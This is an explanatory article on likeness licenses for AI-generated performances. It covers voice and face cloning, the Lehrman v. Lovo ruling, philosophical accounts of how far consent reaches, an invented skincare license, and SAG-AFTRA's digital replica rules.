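# How AI systems should enforce the limits of consent for licensed human likenesses

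## Likeness licenses and the parties to them

A likeness license is an agreement in which a person, or someone entitled to act for them, permits stated uses of their likeness, meaning the face, body, voice or manner by which others can recognise them. Models and actors have long signed such agreements for photographs and commercials. A newer kind lets a company use AI to generate performances the person never gave. The person granting permission is the licensor, and the company receiving it is the licensee. The license's scope is the set of uses it permits, defined by product, medium, place, tone and duration.

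The Hong Kong actor Lawrence Ng, who is 62, made a deal of this newer kind. He sold his image rights to a production company, which used AI to recreate him at age 20 for an upcoming film. Ng did no acting for it. He told reporters he had seen the final product and was satisfied, according to AsiaOne's *Lawrence Ng sells image rights to AI film, gets paid without acting* (2026).

Ng could check the result because there was only one film. Other licensees keep generating material for months, often with software that a third company runs, and nobody shows the person depicted each result. Whether the output stays within scope then depends on the generator (the AI system that produces the images, video, speech or text) and its operator. The operator may be an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as commissioning and publishing an advertisement. The practical problem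 is how such systems can keep to terms they may never have received.

### How one recording session yields unlimited output

Voice cloning starts with a general model of human voices and adapts it to one person using a sample of their speech. Binker Cosen (2026) notes in *Illusions of Control*, a law journal article on consumer replica products, that the voice company ElevenLabs asks for only ten to thirty seconds of audio. Quick methods typically condense the sample into a set of numbers describing the speaker, which the model uses each time it reads out a new text. Slower methods change the model itself by training it further on the person's recordings. Either way, the user then types a script and gets back speech.

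Faces need slightly more material. One guide that Binker Cosen cites suggests fifteen to fifty photographs, or at least ten video clips of ten seconds each. Some platforms record the person reading sentences to a camera so that the software can model how the face moves during speech. The result is a reusable presenter that can deliver any script. Other companies use a person's emails, messages and transcripts to build persona replicas, which imitate how that person writes and what they would be likely to answer.

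Before digital replicas, an advertiser that wanted an actor to record a second script had to book the actor again. The actor could then ask what the new script was for, name a price or turn the job down. With a replica, the advertiser can produce new recordings without going back to the actor, so the written terms have to set the limits that the actor could previously set at each booking.

In the New York federal case *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voiceovers by subscription. They alleged that Lovo's representatives approached them through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, without naming the company. The representatives told Lehrman that his recordings were for internal, academic research, and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside would hear. Lovo paid Lehrman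 $1,200 and Sage $400. According to the complaint, it then cloned both voices and offered the clones to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast episode he had never recorded.

The actors estimate in their complaint that hundreds of thousands of projects could be using Lehrman's voice. Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned" and that sales of the two voices were negligible. Oetken was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he took the actors' account as true without testing it, and the figure is still their own guess. The technical point holds whatever the number, because Oetken described the alleged clone as "capable of saying anything, forever", from a small snippet of audio.

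That open-endedness affected the ruling on deadlines. New York gives people one year to sue over the commercial use of their voice, and the year normally runs from first publication. Lovo had first published the clones well over a year before the lawsuit. Earlier cases had concerned a fixed photograph or a single broadcast commercial. Oetken let the claims proceed anyway, because a clone keeps producing new clips and each new publication may start the year again.

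### Likeness, digital replica and synthetic performer

In law, "likeness" often covers much more than a photograph. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), in slides on digital replicas, describes the older American laws as covering lookalikes, soundalikes and "persona", however they are created. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, recounts two of the cases behind that reading. Ford and its advertising agency hired a backup singer to imitate Bette Midler, and a jury awarded her $400,000. Samsung ran an advertisement with a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board, and an appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over it. In both cases, the audience could tell who was meant. One judge, Alex Kozinski, warned at the time that the right had grown too broad, and the robot case supports his view.

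A digital replica is a digital version of an identifiable person that can produce performances the person never gave. In an early definition from film, *Digital Replicas* (Curren, 2023) used the term for a computer-generated image that recreates an actor's face, body, voice and movement. Its example was James Dean, who died in 1955 and whom filmmakers cast in a movie in 2019.

Legislators later adopted the term "digital replica" in response to deepfakes, and most of them added a test of realism or deception. A New York statute covers a simulation so close that "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" it from the real voice or likeness. California and Illinois also emphasise high realism and likely confusion. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the term to recordings that "realistically but falsely depict an individual", whether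 or not the individual agreed. The European Union's AI Act defines deepfakes rather than replicas, but its definition also requires that the material would falsely appear authentic.

Binker Cosen objects that these tests suit fraud and misinformation, while many replicas now involve disclosure, consent and no intent to fool anyone. The article proposes a definition by function, with four parts:

- The replica refers to a specific, identifiable human being. Perfect realism is unnecessary.
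- It persists, so that people can store it, copy it and use it again.
- It works without the person performing at that moment.
- It can recombine what it has learned into new material, on subjects the person never addressed.

The two approaches classify some ordinary cases differently. An animated version of an actor might be plainly a cartoon, labelled as AI, and able to speak any script in a stylised version of the actor's voice. Nobody would mistake it for the actor, so it fails the realism test, but it meets all four parts of Binker Cosen's test. A single doctored photograph of the same actor can pass for real, so it counts as a replica under the Copyright Office's wording. Binker Cosen's test excludes it because it is one finished picture and can produce nothing further.

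The functional definition is the better starting point for licensing. An actor who agreed to advertise shoes and then appears in a political advertisement has the same complaint whether or not a label discloses the use of AI. The functional definition also focuses on the system that makes the recordings, while the Copyright Office's definition applies to the recordings themselves. A license has to deal with both, since a company may have permission to hold a replica but not to publish a particular recording made with it.

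The requirement of persistence is the weak part of the narrower definition. Many generators can now produce a video of a person from a photograph submitted with the request, without anyone first building a lasting model of that person. It would be odd if such a video fell outside the terms of a license merely because the company kept nothing afterwards. The wider definition given above avoids this because it doesn't require persistence.

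A synthetic performer is a generated human figure that is not recognisable as any real person. The term comes from New York's advertising law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which requires whoever produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer in it if they have actual knowledge of it. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. The law took effect on June 9, 2026, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's briefing *AI is rewriting the rules on likeness*.

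A synthetic performer needs no likeness license because there is no real person whose consent is required. But whether a performer counts as synthetic depends on whether viewers recognise a real person, regardless of the maker's intention. If an advertiser generates an anonymous woman in her forties and she looks like a well-known actress, the advertiser may still be using that actress's likeness.

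### Three rights in one recording

At least three separate rights are involved when a company pays for a recording of an actor, though the company may believe it has bought the actor's voice. The Lovo ruling is useful because Judge Oetken had to deal with each right in turn.

Copyright protects the recording or photograph as a work and belongs to whoever made it or acquired the rights, who is often not the person shown. It does not protect identity. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a replica of someone's image or voice alone would not infringe copyright. Oetken therefore let Sage sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in a pitch to investors. He dismissed the copyright claims over what the clone produced, because American copyright law allows new recordings that imitate the sounds in an old one, however closely. He also dismissed the claims about training the model on the recordings,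 but on the narrower ground that the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, and he gave them leave to try again.

The right to control one's likeness protects the person. New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Lovo argued that because the state had amended its law in 2021 to cover digital replicas of the dead, the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Judge Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to repeat it. He saw no reason to treat voices differently, and Lovo's sale of the clones under invented names did not change his conclusion.

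Contractual permission is the license itself. In this case it consisted of Fiverr chat messages answering the actors' questions about how Lovo would use the recordings. Oetken found that these messages could plausibly form a binding contract with limits on use. Fiverr's standard terms also limited use. A basic voiceover purchase excluded commercials, and broader rights cost extra, which Lovo conceded it had not bought.

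A contract generally binds only those who made it, and the podcast's producers had promised Lehrman nothing. The right in a likeness can also be enforced against people outside the contract. A licensee that exceeds its license may therefore both break the contract and infringe the likeness right, because it is using the likeness without consent. A company can own all the footage from an old commercial without having permission to generate a new one with the same face. Fine observes in *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries* that privacy law adds little help here, because it mostly governs how companies collect and process personal data. With a synthetic likeness, the analysis shifts to authorization, which means valid permission from the right person for this use at this time.

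In the United States, the right to control the commercial use of one's identity is called the right of publicity. It grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 posters, and public reaction led the state to pass a privacy statute a year later. In 1953 a federal appeals court held that baseball players could license their pictures exclusively, and gave the right its present name. Rijo cites a count of 35 states that recognised it by 2020. Protection varies widely by state. Many states cover only commercial uses, and protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California and potentially forever in Tennessee. Several states have recently added laws on digital replicas, which generally require explicit consent for commercial use, according to WashU Law's *Intellectual Property*, a university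 overview. There is no federal right of publicity yet. The NO FAKES Act, which would create one for AI replicas of voice and appearance, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on June 18, 2026 and went to the full Senate, Lathrop GPM reports. The law may offer less protection in other countries. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported that Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and other British actors published an open letter in November 2026 demanding urgent action against deepfakes.

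### Who knows what the license permits

There are usually several companies between the person who gives permission and the audience that sees the result, and most of them never read the license.

The performer knows what they agreed to, or at least what they thought they agreed to. A talent agent often negotiates the terms and keeps the paperwork. The agency WME told the U.S. Copyright Office about deals to use its clients' likenesses in AI products. If the performer is dead, the estate may be the licensor, but only where the law gives it rights to license. Mondaq's *Digital resurrection* cites California as a state where estates can control and license an actor's likeness, while other states recognise no such right after death.

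The licensee's lawyers keep its signed copy of the contract, but the people who write the scripts work in marketing or at an outside advertising agency. They may have only a one-line summary of the terms, or a folder of approved footage with no summary.

The next party is the deployer, the company that offers the generator or agent to users and sets the rules it works under. It receives the user's request and the uploaded photographs or recordings. Some deployers also check that the person agreed to have the replica made. Synthesia, which sells video avatars, requires a live consent recording by the same person who appears in the footage, as Binker Cosen notes. The recording is good evidence that the person took part, but it does not show which products the replica may advertise, or until when. Deployers restrict what users can generate mostly through their own general rules on prompts and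 outputs, which they enforce automatically. Binker Cosen argues more broadly that control over a replica gradually moves to the platform, which decides on safeguards, pricing and whether a customer can take the replica elsewhere.

A deployer's assurance to its customers is poor evidence of what the performer agreed to. Lovo, which was both licensee and deployer, promised paying subscribers "full commercial rights" in whatever they generated, but subscribers had no way of knowing about the chat messages with Lehrman and Sage. Oetken held that a false statement about licensing is not false advertising under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, though he allowed claims under state consumer protection law.

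The model developer trains the underlying model and may be yet another company. Adobe, for instance, has put other companies' video models in its editing program Premiere. A developer whose model is used this way will seldom know that a particular license exists. Tennessee imposes liability on those who distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce identifiable people without authorization, but a general-purpose video model probably doesn't fit that description.

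The publisher, such as a social network, website or television channel, sees little besides the finished advertisement, and the law gives it few reasons to ask for more. California, Pennsylvania and Ohio exempt advertising media from publicity claims unless they know that a use is unauthorized, and New York's synthetic performer law exempts them regardless of what they know. A file may arrive with a provenance record, which describes where it came from and how it was changed. This record can show that a particular tool made the video in March, but it can't establish whether the actor permitted it.

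The performer and the talent agent, at the start of the licensing chain, know the terms best, but the deployer is in the best position to stop an unlicensed performance before it is made. The deployer is typically two contracts away from the performer, because it deals with the licensee, which dealt with the performer or the talent agent.

### An example: the skincare license

An invented license makes these problems easier to discuss. An actor signs the following terms with a skincare company.

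| Term | What the actor permits |
|---|---|
| Likeness | Face and voice, for AI-generated performances |
| Product | The company's moisturiser line only |
| Medium | Paid online video advertisements |
| Territory | United States and Canada |
| Period | 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Tone | Warm and sincere |
| Exclusions | No medical claims and no politics |

Much of this is ordinary. Advertising licenses normally limit media, territory, product category and duration, as Rijo explains, and companies handled such limits for decades before AI. The exclusions are realistic too. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news outlet, advises people drafting replica clauses to define exactly what they are replicating (voice, face, body, mannerisms, past performances) and to consider barring political, religious or illegal uses and categories such as gambling and smoking.

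Suppose the company's marketing staff type their requests into a video generator whose deployer has never seen the contract. Anyone with the table could easily judge some of these requests. The license doesn't cover a shampoo advertisement, a radio spot for the moisturiser, or a video advertisement that first runs on 1 March 2027. Other requests are harder to judge even with the table. A line in which the actor promises that the cream "calms angry skin" might be a medical claim or just the way people talk about moisturiser. A French version for Quebec is within the licensed territory, but it would show the actor speaking a language they may not know.

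The license covers the actor's face and voice but has no terms on the actor's body and mannerisms, though a video of a person talking will usually show both. It also has no term on whether the company may use the actor's footage to train another model. The Texas Lawbook warns about this gap in real contracts.

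## What determines how far a consent reaches

Two honest people can sign the same license and later disagree about what it permits. Suppose that in June 2026 the skincare company from the invented license adds a day cream with sun protection to its moisturiser line. Its marketing staff want a video of the actor recommending the cream for the beach. The actor objects that they agreed to advertise moisturiser, not sunscreen. The company replies that the cream belongs to "the company's moisturiser line", as the license requires, but the parties agreed on that wording before the cream existed.

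Philosophers distinguish whether someone consented from which actions the consent permits. Bromwich (2023), reviewing Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021), gives an example of the second question. If I lend you my new car, you may run errands in it but not enter it in a demolition derby, even though neither of us mentioned derbies. Dougherty's book compares three accounts of what sets the limit.

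### Intention, communication and evidence

On the mental account, an action falls within a consent if and only if the person intends to release the other party from the duty not to do it. Woodard explains the account's appeal in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. Consent lets people control what others may do to them, and control over whether they consent is of little use without control over what they consent to. If the actor meant to allow face creams but not sun products, the sunscreen video falls outside the consent, even though the company had no way of knowing.

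The successful communication account adds the requirement that the person convey the permission and the other party understand it correctly, on the grounds that a permission nobody has understood can't guide anyone's behaviour. This account also excludes the sunscreen video, because the company could not correctly recognise an intention that the actor never had. The two accounts would give different results if the actor was happy to advertise sunscreen and assumed that the license covered it, while the company's lawyer read the term narrowly. The actor would then have consented to the video on the mental account, but not on the communication account.

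The communication account fits two people talking better than a company. The lawyer who negotiated the license may have understood the actor perfectly, while the scriptwriter at an outside agency knows nothing about the actor's wishes. It is unclear whose understanding should count.

Dougherty rejects both accounts because they make the person's intention necessary. In Woodard's illustration of the objection, the owner of a summer house tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The guest may surely bring it, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Similarly, if the company had attached a product list that included a sun cream, and the actor had signed without reading it, the actor could hardly complain about a sun cream advertisement.

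Private willingness isn't enough for consent either. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, recounts Dougherty's case of a car owner who would gladly let anyone use the car but has never told anybody. A stranger who breaks in and drives it still acts without consent. Dougherty therefore holds that consent requires behaviour that expresses the person's will, either by permitting an act or by asking for it.

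On Dougherty's own account, the evidential one, the scope of that consent depends on what the evidence supports about the person's intention. An action falls within the scope at a given time only if it meets three conditions:

1. The person has given consent and has not since revoked it.
2. The reliable evidence now available sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intends the consent to apply to this action.
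3. The evidence that the other party would have after making the inquiries they ought to make sufficiently supports it too.

Evidence is reliable, in this sense, when both parties must reasonably accept that it is relevant to interpreting the consent. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and knowledge of the person, and no type of evidence automatically outranks the others. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

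The evidence is mixed on whether the actor's consent covers the sunscreen video. The actor agreed to a line of products rather than to a named cream, which suggests that some products could be added later. But the line contained no sun products when the actor signed, and the actor excluded medical claims. Advertisements for sun protection tend to make health claims, and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration regulates sunscreen as a drug.

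The third condition probably decides this case. Emailing the actor's talent agent takes very little effort, and the advertisement may run for months, so the company ought to ask. If the agent would have answered that the actor was negotiating with a sun-care brand, the video is out of scope. If the company's files contain a message from the actor asking when the line would get a sun cream to promote, the video is probably in scope.

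### Objections to the evidential account

Ichikawa objects that Dougherty makes consent depend on how much the other party has found out. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English and the doctor can't tell whether the patient understood, then on Dougherty's principle the patient has not yet consented. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and which medical terms they know, and concludes that the patient did mean to agree, the consent comes to cover the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing more.

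Ichikawa would separate the duty not to act without consent from a further duty to make sure that one has it. A doctor who operates without checking for consent is careless, but doesn't assault a patient who had in fact agreed. Woodard raises a similar worry, and adds that defenders of the mental account can answer cases like the Labrador by saying that the owner didn't consent to that dog, but the guest is blameless for acting on what looked like consent.

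For a license, this dispute matters mainly after publication, because both philosophers would have the company ask before it releases the sunscreen video. Suppose it doesn't ask, and it later turns out that the actor had always meant to include sunscreen. On Dougherty's principle, the company may have used the actor's likeness without consent. On Ichikawa's view, it had consent but was reckless about it. Ichikawa's view is more useful to anyone reviewing a system's decisions because it separates whether there was consent from whether the company was reckless. A reviewer needs that distinction to tell a lucky guess from a careful check when both produce the same permitted advertisement.

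His other objection concerns preferences that nobody has voiced. In his example, a surgeon with a foreign medical degree works in a xenophobic town. Any patient might object to foreign training, so on Dougherty's principle the surgeon would have to investigate each patient's views, and operating without doing so would be assault. Ichikawa finds it implausible that this would be assault, even for patients who do hold such views. Advertisements raise the same difficulty, since an actor might object to the music, a leather sofa or a joke about ageing. If every possible objection put a video outside the actor's consent, the company could publish almost nothing. A written license helps because it lets the actor name what matters to them.

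Woodard's practical complaint is harder to answer. Applying the principle requires weighing conventions, history, stakes and the burden of asking, and people in a dispute will disagree about what is reasonable. Dougherty's examples supply the facts, unlike real disputes. The parties to a license can at least reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on who answers questions about unclear terms, how quickly, and what happens if nobody answers.

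### Consent to a type of use

When an advertiser had to book the actor for every recording, the actor consented to each one. Under the skincare license, the actor instead consents to a type of use, namely paid online video advertisements for moisturiser within certain limits. This suits both sides, because the company can make 400 videos without calling the actor about each one, and the actor doesn't have to read every script.

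But every video belongs to many types at once. Take a script in which the actor says, "My skin was raw for years until I found this cream." It is a warm and sincere online advertisement for moisturiser, so it fits the listed terms. It is also an invented piece of the actor's life story, told in the actor's own voice. Agreeing to recommend a cream doesn't obviously include agreeing to that, and the license has no term on the subject. (The line might also count as a medical claim.)

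The car owner who never told anyone shows why silence generally can't count as permission. New York reaches the same result for advertising by requiring written consent. But no license can mention everything, and much of what it leaves out is harmless. The skincare license doesn't mention subtitles, background colours or the actor's shoulders. These are ordinary parts of making the videos the actor permitted, which is strong evidence that the actor accepts them.

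The company can, however, make every permitted advertisement without training another model on the actor's footage, and that model would have separate value. The fact that the license doesn't mention training is therefore no reason to think the actor agreed to it. The invented life story is less clear. Viewers know that advertisements are scripted but may still take a first-person account as true, so the company should ask the actor.

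Whether consent covers a use that the contract doesn't mention also depends on how the contract is written. Such a use is outside the consent if the contract lists permitted uses, but allowed if the contract grants every use except listed exclusions. The recordings in the Lovo case came with terms of both kinds.

### The promises in the Lovo case

Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a basic voiceover use it for any purpose except commercials, and Lovo argued that this included training an AI model. But according to the actors' complaint, as Oetken recounts it, both had asked what the recordings were for before delivering anything.

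In May 2020, Lehrman asked the Lovo employee who had contacted him to guarantee that the scripts would be used only for the buyer's research project. The employee replied, "The scripts will not be used for anything else," and confirmed, when Lehrman asked, that nobody would repurpose the script and use it in a different order. In October 2019, a user whom the actors identify as Lovo co-founder Tom Lee told Sage that internal test scripts "will not require rights of any sort". When she asked for confirmation that nobody would broadcast the recordings, the user repeated that answer.

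According to the complaint, Lovo made Lehrman's clone the default voice of its software and used it in advertisements, tutorials and promotional articles. It also posted on YouTube its 2020 investor pitch, which played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side. The actors allege that Lovo used their recordings to train its voice generator more broadly. After their lawyers wrote to Lovo in 2023, the company confirmed that it had made the two voices from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had since removed the voices from its platform, which the actors dispute.

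Oetken held that the chat messages could plausibly override Fiverr's broader terms. He wrote that making test scripts for radio advertisements "self-evidently does not entail creating commercial AI models". His reasoning resembles the evidential account, since he relied on the words of the messages and the questions that prompted them. But the case doesn't help much in choosing between the three accounts, because on the facts alleged, the actors did not intend to permit cloning, never communicated such permission, and sent messages that are evidence that they gave no such permission.

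The deception also raises the question of whether the actors gave valid consent at all. The 2022 paper *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* proposes that consent is valid only if the person's relevant beliefs are true and the recipient has not misled them. By that standard, even the actors' agreement to the recording sessions is doubtful. New York law is narrower. Oetken dismissed the fraud claim partly because a promise that a company never meant to keep is ordinarily a matter for contract law, and partly because the actors had not identified the type of financial loss that fraud law compensates. That left the contract claim, which depends on the limits in the messages.

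| Claim | Ruling of July 10, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| Commercial use of a voice without written consent (New York Civil Rights Law) | Goes ahead |
| Misleading subscribers about their commercial rights (New York General Business Law) | Goes ahead |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Goes ahead |
| Copyright, for training the model | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
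| Copyright, for the clones and what customers made with them | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed |

The actors then rewrote the training claim, alleging that Lovo copied the recordings "hundreds of thousands of times" during training. On September 15, 2025, Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). In a later reply brief, Lovo (2025) called the claim conclusory and speculative, and argued that the actors still had not explained which of their exclusive rights it had infringed.

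### The argument from unforeseeable outputs

Lehrman and Sage never agreed to be cloned. Some philosophical criticism goes further and casts doubt on the consent of people who do agree. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to the use of their data for training, but "cannot meaningfully consent" to the many outputs that the data might make possible. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They call this the scope problem, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

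1. A person validly consents to a use only if, when agreeing, they can foresee that use well enough to evaluate it.
2. A generator that can reproduce someone's likeness can produce an endless variety of outputs, in contexts that nobody has listed.
3. Nobody can foresee and evaluate all those outputs when agreeing.
4. Therefore nobody can validly consent to everything such a generator may produce.

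The second and third premises are hard to dispute. A voice model can read out any text, and no consent form could describe every text in advance. Medical ethics supports the first premise, as does European data protection law, which requires consent to be specific and informed. A patient agrees to a particular operation with known risks, and Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that comparable consent is possible for generated speech.

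Their main example is a voice actor who permits the use of recordings for audiobook narration. The resulting model could also imitate the actor delivering hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. This danger is real and shows that a limited consent needs enforcement, but it doesn't quite illustrate the conclusion that the actor was unable to give one. The actor never agreed to hate speech, so whoever generates it exceeds a consent that may have been valid for audiobooks.

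The strongest reply is that the first premise is false, because a person only needs to understand the type of use and its limits, not foresee each use. Someone who lends a car for errands can't foresee every errand, but the loan is still valid. Similarly, the actor in the skincare license can judge what it means to appear in moisturiser advertisements for a year without knowing any of the scripts. This reply works only if the limits hold in practice, so each use has to be checked against the agreed type.

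Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. They work at Sony AI, part of a group with large music and film businesses. They describe consent to training as a choice between accepting all future uses of a model and giving up its possible benefits. They propose instead that a system assume no permission by default and check each request against the rights holder's conditions at the moment of generation. Pistilli and Trevelin end close to this position. They see promise in an older proposal to treat consent as a "waiver of normative expectations", with less weight on individual choice in each instance and more on clear boundaries that developers must respect.

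The reply fails for a license that permits any use, in any medium, forever, because a type of use that broad gives the person nothing definite to evaluate. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument succeeds against such licenses.

Checking each video against the license separately can also miss the videos' combined effect. An actor might accept each of 5,000 moisturiser videos and still find that, because there are so many, no other brand will hire them. The actor could have foreseen this risk, though, and a cap on the number of videos would limit it.

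How far a consent reaches also depends on how well the checks work. Binker Cosen observes that automated safeguards on replica platforms can let prohibited uses through and block legitimate ones when they misread intent or context. If a check fails often enough, the person has in practice agreed to something much wider than the type described to them. The bounded-type reply is sound as philosophy, but it protects a particular actor only to the extent that the checks are reliable.

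### What a machine should do with an unclear term

Suppose an AI agent working for the skincare company has the full license and has to decide whether to order the sunscreen video.

On the mental account, everything the agent can read is only evidence of what the actor had in mind, so the agent should ask the actor. But the answer may be unreliable, because the actor would be recalling in June what they meant when they signed, and might by then have an offer from a sun-care brand. The agent would do better to request new permission for the sunscreen video, which makes the old intention irrelevant.

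On the communication account, the agent should search the correspondence for a point where both sides showed they understood the term the same way. If it finds none, the consent doesn't cover sunscreen, however likely the actor would have been to agree. The agent should then describe the planned video to the actor in plain words and wait for confirmation. This is the strictest of the three policies, and the company would lose some advertisements that the actor would gladly have made.

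Under the evidential account, the AI agent can settle some questions alone. If the company renames a licensed cream "lotion", the evidence is strong and the risk is small, so the agent can go ahead. With the sunscreen, it should write to the talent agent first. If the talent agent doesn't reply, the evidence is no stronger than before, and the AI agent should not order the video.

This last policy is the most practical for software because it relies on records and on questions someone can answer. Dougherty's definition of reliable evidence is also useful for an agent that takes its instructions from the licensee. If a marketing brief includes the line "sun products are covered by the license", the actor has no reason to accept that as evidence of what they agreed to, so the agent should give it no weight.

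None of the three accounts specifies how much evidence is enough. The deployer has to set that threshold, and should require more evidence for an advertisement about to be released to the public than for a draft that only the actor and the company will see.

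## What union agreements and statutes require a consent to say

The sunscreen dispute arose because the skincare license described a type of use in a few words and left the rest to interpretation. Performers' unions and some American states try to prevent such disputes by setting minimum requirements for what a consent to a digital replica must say. The most detailed rules come from SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen and voice performers. It bargains separately with film studios, advertisers and video game companies, so the terms for using an actor's face depend on the industry.

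The agreements require a producer, the company that hires the performer, to get clear and conspicuous written consent. The performer must sign for it specifically, and it must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), its memorandum of agreement with the film and television studios, has this wording, and the later agreements for commercials and games repeat it with small changes.

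SAG-AFTRA's bulletin for members, *A.I. Consent* (2024), explains what the words mean. A consent is conspicuous if it stands out from the rest of the contract, for instance in a separate rider or in capital letters. The performer must also be able to sign or initial that part separately, so a bold paragraph isn't enough by itself. Members had asked whether "reasonably" let producers use vague descriptions. The union replied that it was confident an arbitrator would require a specific description, but it cited no decision.

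The bulletin also says that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. The separate signature shows that the performer knew about the replica, but they may have agreed only to get the job.

### What counts as specific

"Reasonably specific" would be hard to apply without examples. The 2025 Commercials Contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) illustrates it with an invented campaign for a light yogurt. A performer appears in one commercial, and the producer wants to use a replica of them in later ones. The performer agrees to a future performance in which their "character floats in order to represent the lightness of advertiser's yogurt". The contract then sets out what the producer may generate.

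| What the producer wants | New consent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The performer flies or rides a magic carpet | No | It conveys floating or lightness |
| The performer meditates on a mountain | Yes | It is outside the description |
| A voiceover for an unaired demo | Yes | The description was of an on-camera performance |
| A different shirt colour, an echo on the voice, a book in the hand | No | Ordinary editing could do the same |
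| Different hair, eyes or accent | Yes | These are physical traits |
| A shorter cut of a finished commercial | No | It is an edit, for which the performer may be due a fee |

If the performer has died, the producer could still make the magic carpet commercial under the original consent, but would need the estate's permission for the mountain.

Under the contract, a description is specific enough if it conveys what a performer would normally learn at casting and audition, for example from a script or storyboard. The contract's sample description does this in one sentence, and it covers much more than floating. It works because it states the idea behind the commercial, so two people who have never met can agree on whether it covers the magic carpet. The contract's examples are also useful evidence in Dougherty's sense, because both sides negotiated them and neither can easily call them irrelevant.

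They don't include the hardest cases, though. Suppose the performer floats past a customer who is sinking under the weight of a rival's yogurt, and laughs. The scene conveys lightness, so it arguably fits the description, but a performer might well object to mocking another brand. Unless the description explicitly includes it, the producer may not use the replica to change the performer's physical traits, show them nude or partly nude, or create anything "that could be offensive to a reasonable person". The yogurt scene probably isn't offensive enough to be prohibited under that last restriction.

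The skincare license is rather thin by this standard. It specifies the product, medium and tone, but not what the actor will do or say. An actor auditioning for a moisturiser commercial would normally learn more than that. Adding a sentence such as "the actor, at home, recommends the cream for dry skin" would bring the license much closer to the yogurt example.

Producers can record the consent on the Digital Replica Rider, a standard form published by SAG-AFTRA (2026). It has separate sections for creating a replica, using an existing one and generating performances with it. A table lists the permitted uses, with columns for the product, the description and the date the performer was engaged. If the producer leaves the table blank, it may use the replica only for the kinds of digital editing that advertisers did before generative AI. For example, it may recolour the yogurt performer's shirt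 but may not make the performer float. The performer must sign any later change to the intended use.

The default for a blank table is sensible because it lets harmless production work continue and leaves the producer, who wants the new performance, to describe it.

### Commercials and video games

The Commercials Contract lets a producer obtain consent in advance for commercials that the performer hasn't been hired for yet. The union's summary of the deal lists the conditions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025): the consent's description must cover the new performance, the new commercial must be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start within the original commercial's maximum period of use. That period is the longest a commercial may run before the producer has to renegotiate.

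*2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), by DLA Piper, the law firm whose partner led the talks for the advertisers, gives the period as 24 months, beginning ten business days after on-camera filming starts. If filming began on 2 March 2026, the period would run from 16 March 2026 to mid-March 2028. The producer could start a replica commercial at any time before the period ended. It would generally share the original's end date, but would get at least six months of use even if production started in the last week of the period.

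The producer must also make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain consent 48 hours before the recording session, or 24 hours before if it hired the performer at short notice. If it asks only on the day and the performer refuses in good faith, the producer may end the job but must pay the performer for the day. Each new commercial counts as hiring the performer again, normally at one and a half session fees, which gives the producer some reason not to generate hundreds of them.

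The condition about product lines would not settle the sunscreen dispute, because the contract doesn't define a product line. To settle it, the description would have to name the creams or exclude sun products.

Video games pose a different problem because a studio may not know what the replica will say. A player might ask a character anything, and the software would compose an answer and speak it in the performer's voice. The Interactive Media Agreement, which members ratified in July 2025 and which runs to October 2028, covers replicas that generate dialogue during play, which it calls real-time generation.

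The producer must disclose in the consent whether it will use the replica this way. It must also state whether the game is based on earlier intellectual property and whether the performer is reprising a role, according to *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* adds that the description must cover sensitive content, such as profanity and racial slurs.

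Telling a performer that nobody can predict the dialogue is honest, but it doesn't limit the dialogue, so disclosure alone is a weak answer to the scope problem that Pistilli and Trevelin described. In a March 2025 comparison of the two sides' proposals, the union, SAG-AFTRA (2025), also asked for consent to real-time generation to lapse after five years unless the performer renewed it. SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows that the union had by then conceded that the consent would last forever.

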